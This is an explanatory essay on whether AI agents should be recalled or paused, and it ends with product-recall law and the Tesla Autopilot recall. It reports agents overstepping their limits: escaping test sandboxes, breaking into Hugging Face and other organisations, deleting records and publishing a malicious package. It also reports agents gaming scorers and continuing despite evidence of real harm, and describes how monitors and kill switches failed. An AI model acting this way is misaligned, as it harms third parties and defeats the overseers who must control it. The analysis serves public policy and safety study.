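# Should general-purpose AI agents be recalled or paused until they are safe?

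## What AI agents are and what recalling them would mean

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an online account. Companies sell agents to the public for everyday chores, and businesses use them for programming and payments, among other things. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Some critics responded by demanding that companies withdraw agents from the market until they have repaired them, as a carmaker would recall cars with faulty brakes.

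The demand for a recall uses the language of product safety. Judging it requires knowing what sort of product an agent is, and what "recall" could mean for software that mostly runs on its maker's own computers.

### How an agent works

For example, a woman might buy a kettle online, find that the lid does not fit, and ask an agent to return it and get her money back.

An agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. The model cannot open an inbox or click a button on its own. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) transcribed that a model has to generate commands to use an outside tool. For example, the model produces a line that amounts to "search the inbox for kettle", and a second program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, reads the line and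 does the searching. The scaffold runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column on the Argentine news site, compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The scaffold is on the other side, where it reads each slip, runs the errand and controls what information goes back in.

For the kettle, the exchange goes roughly like this. The scaffold sends the model the woman's request and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a command to search her mail. The scaffold runs the search and adds the order confirmation it found to the model's next input. The model outputs a command to open the retailer's returns page. The page asks for a login, and the scaffold supplies the credentials (a password or an access token) she provided when she set up the agent. The form appears, and the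 model outputs an entry for the "reason for return" box. Every pass through the loop consists of an action and an observation. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or spending.

Most of the code in such a system belongs to the scaffold. In March 2026 Anthropic published the source of its programming assistant, Claude Code, by what it called human error: more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around the simple cycle of request, execution and repeat, Infobae reports. (That figure counts code. The choice of the next step still comes from the model.)

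Nobody scripted the agent's steps in advance. If the retailer offers store credit instead of a refund, or wants a photograph of the lid, the model's next output determines what happens, and the woman may only find out afterwards. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) distinguishes agents from conventional software by their ability to make decisions, use tools and work across several systems independently. How much harm a bad decision can do depends largely on the agent's credentials. An agent with access to one shopping account can spoil one purchase, while an agent that also holds her bank login can do much more. Several US banks therefore now place controls outside the model on the agents they run internally. They restrict the agents' credentials, cap how long an agent can keep working, and prepare backup plans in case they have to shut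 one down.

A chatbot might run on the same model. If the woman asked it about the kettle, it would explain the returns policy and perhaps draft an email, which she would decide whether to send. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it affects anything, whereas an agent's bad command takes effect as soon as the scaffold executes it, unless someone has built in a step where the scaffold pauses for approval.

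A general-purpose agent is one that isn't confined to one task or one set of tools. A retailer could build a narrow agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that prints return labels, and nothing its model output could book a flight. An agent with a browser and a few logins can attempt most of what a person can do online. OpenAI sells one called Dots, which the blogger thezvi describes in *AI #188* as an always-on agent that comes with the company's Pro subscription.

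A narrow agent can also become more general after it is sold, while keeping the same name. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), prompted by the UK launch of a personal agent from Meta, points out that an update can give an agent a new data source, permit a new kind of action or reduce human oversight without changing the product's overall purpose. A retailer might accept an agent that checks the status of an order but want to separately review a feature that starts returns or requests refunds.

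### Four measures with similar names

People who want agents stopped ask for several different things, and the words overlap enough to cause real confusion.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Use of the product by people who already have it, until the maker repairs, replaces or refunds it; sales normally stop too | Research, training and testing inside the company | The maker, and through the maker everyone who has the product |
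| Withdrawal | Further supply | Use of every copy already supplied | The maker, and any shop or app store that carries the product |
| Deployment pause | The offer of agents to users, for a time | Research and training | The company or companies that run the agents |
| Development pause | The training or improvement of advanced models, for a time | Sale and use of existing products | The laboratories that train models |

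A pause becomes a moratorium when an authority imposes it on a whole class of products or activities and not on one maker's product.

The difference between a withdrawal and a recall is easier to see with toys than with software. In December 2026 Amazon was removing most children's toys with AI chatbots from its US marketplace, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. This was a withdrawal, because it didn't affect toys that families had already bought. More than 150 child-safety organisations and experts had asked for something closer to a recall, with warnings and refunds for those families. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, also distinguished the two terms on 11 September 2026, when he said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen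 (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The distinctions are less clear for agents, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer can switch it off for all its customers at once, without anyone returning anything. On the first day, a customer could not tell a recall from a deployment pause, because the agent stops responding in both cases. But a recall rests on a claim that the product is defective, and the maker then owes customers a repair, a replacement or a refund. A company that voluntarily pauses deployment has admitted no defect and can resume when it chooses.

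A development pause is very different from a recall, though both are described as "stopping AI". OpenAI announced a pause in September 2026, halting training of its latest models and promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). The pause applied only to OpenAI, which was launching Dots at about the same time. People dealing with agents already in use, such as a customer waiting for a refund, would have noticed no change.

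A recall could apply to models or to agents. Regnier spoke of models, whereas the American demand is about agents. One model can power a chatbot, a programming tool and a thousand agents built by other companies. Recalling the model would shut down all of these, while recalling only the agents would leave the model available for answering questions.

### Marcus's proposal

Gary Marcus (2026) makes the most explicit demand for a recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, published on 10 October. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. A *New York Times* story about incidents at Anthropic prompted the post. He had long thought that OpenAI was handling the problem badly, and he concluded from similar trouble at a second company that the current generation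 of agents could not be trusted. He wrote that they should be taken off the market, "just like a car with defective brakes," until they can be fixed.

The comparison implies that the fault lies in the product, whoever is driving, and that the maker can repair it. Marcus also offers evidence about the makers, quoting David Robinson, who had recently left the industry. Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that the companies' internal controls fall far short of what the world expects of a nuclear power plant. He describes himself as a writer and not a scientist, and his testimony is about working conditions, so it supports the charge that the companies are careless more directly than the charge that the agents are defective.

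Marcus calls the Trump administration's request for more disclosure "anemic" and says the administration should have imposed a temporary recall well before now.

Marcus reached this position in steps. In a PBS interview on 31 August (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*), he asked for industry standards that evolve over time and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. Four days later, after news of an incident that OpenAI had reportedly kept quiet for weeks, Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, called on Congress or the White House to halt that one company. He suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider runs a company until it has dealt with its core problems. By 26 September, Axios had reported problems beyond OpenAI, and Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*,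 asked for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents "until this mess can be sorted out". His remedy changed with the evidence. Receivership replaces a company's management, which is the natural suspect when only one company has trouble, but when several do, the product looks like the common factor.

The scope has shifted as well. In September he wrote of "general-purpose agents", in October of "open-ended" agents with internet access. He does not define "open-ended", but it seems to mean much the same as general-purpose, so the October version adds the internet as a second condition. An agent that works inside a closed network would escape it, and so would the retailer's narrow two-tool agent. On 24 November Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, dropped "open-ended" and wrote simply of agents with internet access, which on a literal reading takes in the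 retailer's agent too, if it works online. He explains there that the issue is whether people can control the models and whether the models have the run of the internet, and that how "powerful" they are matters less. A chatbot with no tools stays on sale under every version. (Many chatbots now search the web, so anyone drafting an actual order would have to draw that line with some care.)

In the November post, Marcus also changes who should act first. He says the companies should pull these agents voluntarily until they have "adequate safety solutions", and the federal government should step in if they refuse. In the table's terms, this is a voluntary deployment pause backed by a compulsory measure. Read strictly, "off the market" means a withdrawal, which would leave current subscribers with their agents, but his comparison with brakes only makes sense if he means the agents should be pulled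 from existing users too.

### An earlier recall demand, and a different kind of pause

The idea of recalling AI systems is older than the incidents. Hilary Sutcliffe (2023) argued for a recall in *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, an essay published on 26 April 2023 by the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit where she served on an advisory board. She thought a proposal then circulating for a six-month pause in research was aimed at the wrong thing. She preferred the term "product recall" to "moratorium", "ban" or "pause on research" because, she wrote, large language models such as ChatGPT and Bard were a faulty product that should never have gone on sale. Unlike a research pause, a recall as she uses the term puts the burden of proof on the makers, who must show society and regulators that the product is safe before the public can use it.

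She also expected a recall to be cheap. Toyota had spent $3.2 billion recalling 8.1 million cars over a sticking accelerator pedal, and Volkswagen had recalled 11 million over falsified emissions, which she estimated cost $18 billion including legal bills. An AI recall would only require three companies to take down software that, she said, was making them no money. Her point about revenue, made in 2023, does not apply to agents in 2026. OpenAI bundles Dots with a paid subscription, and Marcus himself says that companies pressed on with agents because they use far more computation than chatbots and so bring in more revenue.

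Sutcliffe is more specific than Marcus about the procedure for a return to market. In her proposal, a global coalition of citizens, academics, politicians, regulators and businesses would first agree on what is acceptable, which trade-offs serve society, and how to achieve this technically and legally. Her essay is about chatbots, so it offers an argument but no evidence about agents.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont instead wants to pause AI development, which he and Representative Greg Casar proposed in a bill in September 2026. On 22 October he posted "Pause AI NOW!" in response to an Axios report about agents inside customers' accounts at large US banks, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*. In some cases customers had given an agent their login, which most banks prohibit. In others, agents appeared to have acted independently of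 their users' instructions. The banks were struggling to tell authorised activity from unauthorised activity.

A halt to training does not match the trigger very well, because agents that already have access to bank accounts would keep it and go on running on existing models. Marcus's recall would remove those agents from the accounts but let the laboratories continue training. Someone could consistently support both measures or only one, and an argument for one gives very little support to the other.

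### The recall argument in five premises

The argument below combines what Marcus and Sutcliffe assert with what they need to assume, since neither sets the case out formally.

1. The general-purpose agents now on sale are defective: they have a property that makes them less safe than the law or their users may fairly expect.
2. Products with defects of this kind should leave the market until their makers have repaired them.
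3. An authority can order a recall of these agents, and the recall would remove the hazard.
4. The recall would be worth its cost, and no milder measure would do.
5. There is an identifiable point at which agents count as fixed.

The conclusion is that the authorities should recall general-purpose agents now and keep them off the market until they reach that point.

Marcus states premises 1 and 2 outright and uses the defective brakes to support premise 2. He assumes premise 3 when he appeals to the White House. Sutcliffe's remarks on Toyota and Volkswagen concern the cost half of premise 4. On premise 5, Marcus writes "until they can be fixed" and "adequate safety solutions", which assumes that such a point exists, but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise it. Sutcliffe leaves that for her coalition to decide. The proposal needs premise 5 to count as temporary, because the other four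 premises alone would support taking agents off the market with no date or test for bringing them back.

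## What agents have done without permission

The premise that the agents on sale are defective rests mainly on a run of incidents that came to light between July and October 2026. Most happened while developers were training or testing their models, although several of the models involved are also on sale. Agents act in three settings. In training and internal use, the developer's own staff run the model. In evaluations, testers give the model tasks to measure what it can do, often with safeguards off so that they can see its full ability. In products, a customer runs the agent with whatever protections the developer ships. A recall takes agents away from customers, so it would not have directly stopped any of the incidents that happened in training or testing.

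Those cases are still relevant to the premise, because developers often test the same models they sell. If the fault is in the model, customers are exposed to it too, unless the product's safeguards contain it. So it matters both where a case occurred and whether customers can buy the model involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the most serious case to be one that arose during an OpenAI evaluation in July. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other was an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. Some of them got out of the test environment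 on 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI's August technical report lists what the agents reached. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They used an account at a second organisation, which OpenAI does not name, to store some of what they took. An attack on OpenAI's own package server also involved a RubyGem (a package of Ruby code). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

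Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. There had been earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of these had found an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices for the investigation, along with a colleague from Redwood Research.

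Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the vulnerability they were given could not be exploited. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that this 22% made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for the answers. Either way, the agents were trying to score well on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

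METR acknowledges limits to its investigation. Its staff spent six days on site, relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

### Other cases involving OpenAI

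Some of the other OpenAI cases seem to have come from training. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that a group of the company's agents took over a German website in spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found close to 30 agent edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a problem in Iowa cancer statistics. Agents working on crime data also left one user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University. The messages are about assigned problems, which suggests that the agents were being trained or tested rather than working for customers.

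The Australian case had the largest political effect. OpenAI agents got into a portal that Services Australia runs for reporting Medicare statistics and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* describes the target as the national healthcare database, which suggests patient records, but a statistics portal is narrower than that. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. By then it was reviewing what its models had done during training and evaluation, so the breach probably didn't come from a customer's agent, though the timing doesn't rule that out.

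OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with the websites of the US Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The research lab Transluce had found the failed attempt on the Education Department. According to Common Dreams, the *New York Times* reported that none of these cases was a breach. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took the American confirmation as a sign of "dozens" of cases of unauthorised access.

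OpenAI found 53 instances in which images that ChatGPT users had uploaded ended up on public image-hosting sites. This leak is hard to classify. It seems to have happened during training, since the users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but it exposed customers. Recalling agents would not have protected them unless OpenAI had also stopped training on user uploads.

In the other case, on 20 September, an internal research model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The harm was slight, but people's ability to stop an agent is one of the things anyone would want to check in a product.

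### Anthropic's cases

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September it had found a fourth case, from January. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts named a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

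Anthropic described the four cases in its September assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and compromised one company's application. It stopped after writing in its reasoning that the environment was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Opus 4.7's deletion of records is one of the few acts of outright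 destruction in the 2026 record.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess it separately.

Anthropic published milder cases on 9 October. Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form instead of the practice copy. Mythos 5 accessed public data that a local government charges for, and did much the same on a state agency's site during internal use by an Anthropic researcher. Most of these cases occurred during internal tests, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports.

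On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to remember someone who matched a description, but the page described no suspect. The police system flagged the message as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police in the week the incident was reported. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

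Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the earlier breaches and describes their real-world impact as "minimal" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that, to the company's knowledge, none of these cases involved customer data.

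### What has happened in customers' hands

Fewer cases are documented for products, and they are smaller. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. The request was innocent and nobody had set up a cybersecurity test, so this is the closest consumer equivalent to the laboratory breaches, though it is a single case involving one gym class.

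A Greek photographer known as Tassos M asked an agent to sort his files and it deleted them, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body for England and Wales. He accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much. The agents that American banks found in customers' accounts in October also count as acting without permission, although a customer giving an agent a login is a different problem from an agent acting against its user's instructions.

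A larger collection comes from *Scheming in the Wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The study identified 698 incidents in which deployed systems acted deceptively or outside their instructions, and the count rose 4.9-fold over those six months, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. These incidents are more relevant to a recall than anything in ExploitGym because they happened in ordinary use. But people post the conversations that surprise them. The count would also have risen, even if the agents had not changed, if more people used agents in March than in October or if posting about misbehaving agents had become fashionable.

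The small number of serious cases from products doesn't show that products are safe, because the companies have searched hardest elsewhere. OpenAI says its review covers training and evaluation, and expects it to take months. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including those from its red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses), evaluations, training environments and subagents. Neither company has published a comparable search of what agents did for paying customers. Customers may also never find out how an agent did what they asked, such as how it got them a place in a class.

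### Tens of thousands of incidents

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Marcus put the number in his headline, calling it an "incident toll", and complained that the government had not ordered a product recall.

Mills counts any step by a frontier model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, from bypassing a guardrail to hijacking a website, so the category is much wider than the casualties that the word "toll" suggests. It includes failed attempts, as well as incidents from tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, where some incidents are to be expected. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus asks about the rest, which is a fair question, since "most" of tens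 of thousands could leave out thousands. Mills does not say how many incidents did cause harm or how many arose in products, although some happened outside the laboratories.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Newspapers reported the attack on Hugging Face as a single event, but about 700 agents took part. Anthropic's four breaches came from seven runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same company.

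The larger problem is that a failure rate depends on how many times a failure could have happened, and Mills's sources give only the number of failures with any precision. They say that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs "or more". If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in ten over 300,000 runs, which no one would tolerate in a product, but one in 10,000 over 300 million runs. And if many of the runs were tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, even an accurate rate would measure how often models fail under provocation, which is not what a customer needs to know.

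Some of the counts do come with denominators, and they show how much depends on the choice.

| What was counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Claude breached a real organisation, July review | 6 | 141,006 evaluation runs that might have reached the internet | About 1 in 23,500 |
| The same, September review | 7 | Roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds | About 1 in 69 million |
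| OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Tens of thousands launched | Roughly 1% to 4% |
| Attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to leave its test environment | Not published | Test runs that the model could not complete any other way | 1.5% |
| Incidents in transcripts on X | 698 | More than 180,000 that users chose to post | About 0.4% |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites six runs in 141,006 and cautions that two laboratories' disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Between July and September, Anthropic added one run to the count and multiplied the denominator by about 3,400. The rate fell by a factor of about 3,000, but this doesn't mean Claude became that much safer, because most of the added transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Nobody has published the denominator that a recall would need, which is the number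 of sessions in which a customer's agent, with its usual protections on, met an obstacle it could get round by overstepping.

Incident databases don't show how often agents act without permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most careful of them, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and grades each for how far the agent overreached and how much it concealed. METR drew 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported anonymously. It left out evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, which would have inflated the count. But 21 of the public cases come from Anthropic's system cards (documents published about new models), so a company that discloses more looks worse. METR believes that most of the public cases happened in real use, but it doesn't separate use by a developer's own engineers from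 use by customers. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that covers far more, with less checking. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated that attributes the Anthropic breaches to misconfigured test environments. That fairly reflected what Anthropic had said in July, but within days of the entry's date, 1 September, Anthropic had changed its view.

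According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

### Bad tests or badly trained agents

People who think the incidents are weak evidence about products point to the conditions under which they happened. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows more about containment than about the attacker, and that security engineers have known its lessons for thirty years. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies attribute much of the blame to minor operational mistakes and impossible tasks. Anthropic agrees that its breaches would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its *Improving our alignment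 and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed recent evaluations inside its own sandboxes (sealed test environments) and found configuration errors that models had used, but none that led to a compromise outside the sandboxes.

With products, the equivalent of misconfiguring a test is granting permissions carelessly. Tassos M gave an agent access to files he couldn't risk losing. ICAEW cites a survey by the research firm Monte Carlo in which 64% of enterprise leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. On the view that such mistakes are to blame, the remedy is stronger safeguards and fewer permissions, and agents can stay on sale in the meantime.

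But an open connection explains only how the agents could reach someone else's computer. Plenty of software has internet access and doesn't break into companies when it gets stuck. Something about these models made them carry on, and both developers looked for the cause in the models' training.

OpenAI's evidence is more direct. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that the scorer had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy, and got full credit. Over one of the runs that produced the internal research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often, and serious unauthorised communication between agents also became more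 frequent. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

This fault is hard to train away because it is very close to behavior the company wants. Customers pay for agents that don't give up, and OpenAI notes that finding a shortcut is often what a good agent should do.

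Anthropic reached a similar view through experiments. In July it had called its breaches closer to operational failures because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, each time editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of output from the incident, without the preceding history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets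 evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

Opus 4.7's attack is harder to blame on the test alone. In its reasoning text, the model correctly identified the target as a real company, but then assumed that the company was part of the exercise, hardly questioned this, and attacked. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt would have made the attack less likely.

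The training explanation also has weak points. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, though one would expect it to if training directly rewarded it. OpenAI's clearest findings are about a model it never sold.

Even so, the training explanation has better support, because it explains what the agents did once they were out, which the configuration errors do not. That September, a panel of experts at the United Nations also saw a problem beyond individual tests, warning that the guardrails on AI are "unraveling", Common Dreams reported.

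### Whether the models on sale share the fault

Released models took part in the breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role at Hugging Face than the research model, but one of its agents ran code on a production worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Anthropic writes that in its own cases, its production models took harmful actions against real systems.

Newer models behave better but still misbehave. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with no legitimate solution, and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

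Customers buy a model inside a scaffold, with filters and monitors around it, but the testers had switched off much of that protection. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that ship with ChatGPT. OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on runs from the attack. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

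Anthropic's results are more mixed. The cyber filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three breaches it studied in depth, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as a simulation. Anthropic later tested its newer blocking tools on the October cases, and they stopped all of them.

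These are the strongest findings in favour of leaving agents on sale, but they come from the companies that sell them, and the tests replayed attacks those companies already knew about. Anthropic admits that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and some of the executives and researchers who spoke to Mills doubted that any list of forbidden actions could cover everything a resourceful model might try. In the minor case of the Australian's fitness class, the agent overstepped even though nobody had switched off its safeguards for a test.

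The models have a demonstrated fault, but how often it affects customers is unknown. Whether this justifies a recall depends on who has the burden of proof. If makers must show that a product is safe before they sell it, as Sutcliffe proposed for chatbots, the missing failure rate counts against the companies, which have the customer records to calculate it. If an authority must show that a product is unsafe before removing it, the laboratory breaches are good reason to demand those records, but they don't yet prove that the agents people have bought are defective.

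## Product recalls in other industries and how far the comparison holds

A product can have a demonstrated fault without being legally defective. American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a brake line that a worker crimped badly, so it affects only some copies. A design defect is in the plan and affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided if they had known about it.

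The legal category of manufacturing defects fits agents poorly, because every copy of a model is the same file. Disputes would be about design and warnings, and courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the injured person usually has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. States differ over which test they apply, and California lets an injured person win on either.

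The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class would do well under the first test, because an ordinary user expects an assistant to report that the class is full, or perhaps to join the waiting list, but not to hack. Under the second test he would have to name a better design. The most likely candidates are the blocking tools and second-model reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI have already built, which caught most of the attacks when the companies replayed them. A company that sells an agent without such tools is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one that includes them, even if the underlying model is identical.

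Under the EU's new product liability directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The law discussed so far determines who pays after someone has been hurt. Recalls are meant to prevent future injuries, and US vehicle law has a separate test for the defects that justify them. In 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use, including use by owners who mistreat the product in foreseeable ways. The government does not have to identify the engineering cause. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate and on how important the part is to safety. If a court applied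 the same reasoning to agents, it would not help Anthropic that it had found no single root cause for its breaches, but critics would need to show that failures had occurred in customers' use.

### A vehicle recall from complaint to repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to recall a vehicle, but the carmaker usually agrees to a recall before NHTSA orders one. Tesla did so with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The dates below come mostly from Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023).

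| Stage | What happens | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Owners complain, and makers report crashes involving automated driving features | Eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA asks the maker for data and decides whether the problem looks real | Opened 13 August 2021 |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA tests the product and compares it with rivals | Opened 8 June 2022 |
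| Finding | NHTSA tells the maker what it thinks, and the maker decides whether to recall | Meetings from 16 October 2023; Tesla agreed on 5 December |
| Notice | The maker files a report within five working days and writes to owners within 60 days | Filed 12 December 2023; letters planned for 10 February 2024 |
| Remedy | The maker repairs, replaces or refunds the product free of charge | Software update over the air, from about 12 December |
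| Follow-up | The maker files eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones | 89.7% of cars updated by the first report, 98.8% by the eighth |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars covered by the recall as updated by the end of 2025. A recall that requires a visit to a garage commonly leaves a quarter or more of the vehicles unrepaired, so an over-the-air update fixes a far larger share.

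Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. Of the remaining 467, the worst group was 211 crashes in which the car hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough data to show how long it had been in view.

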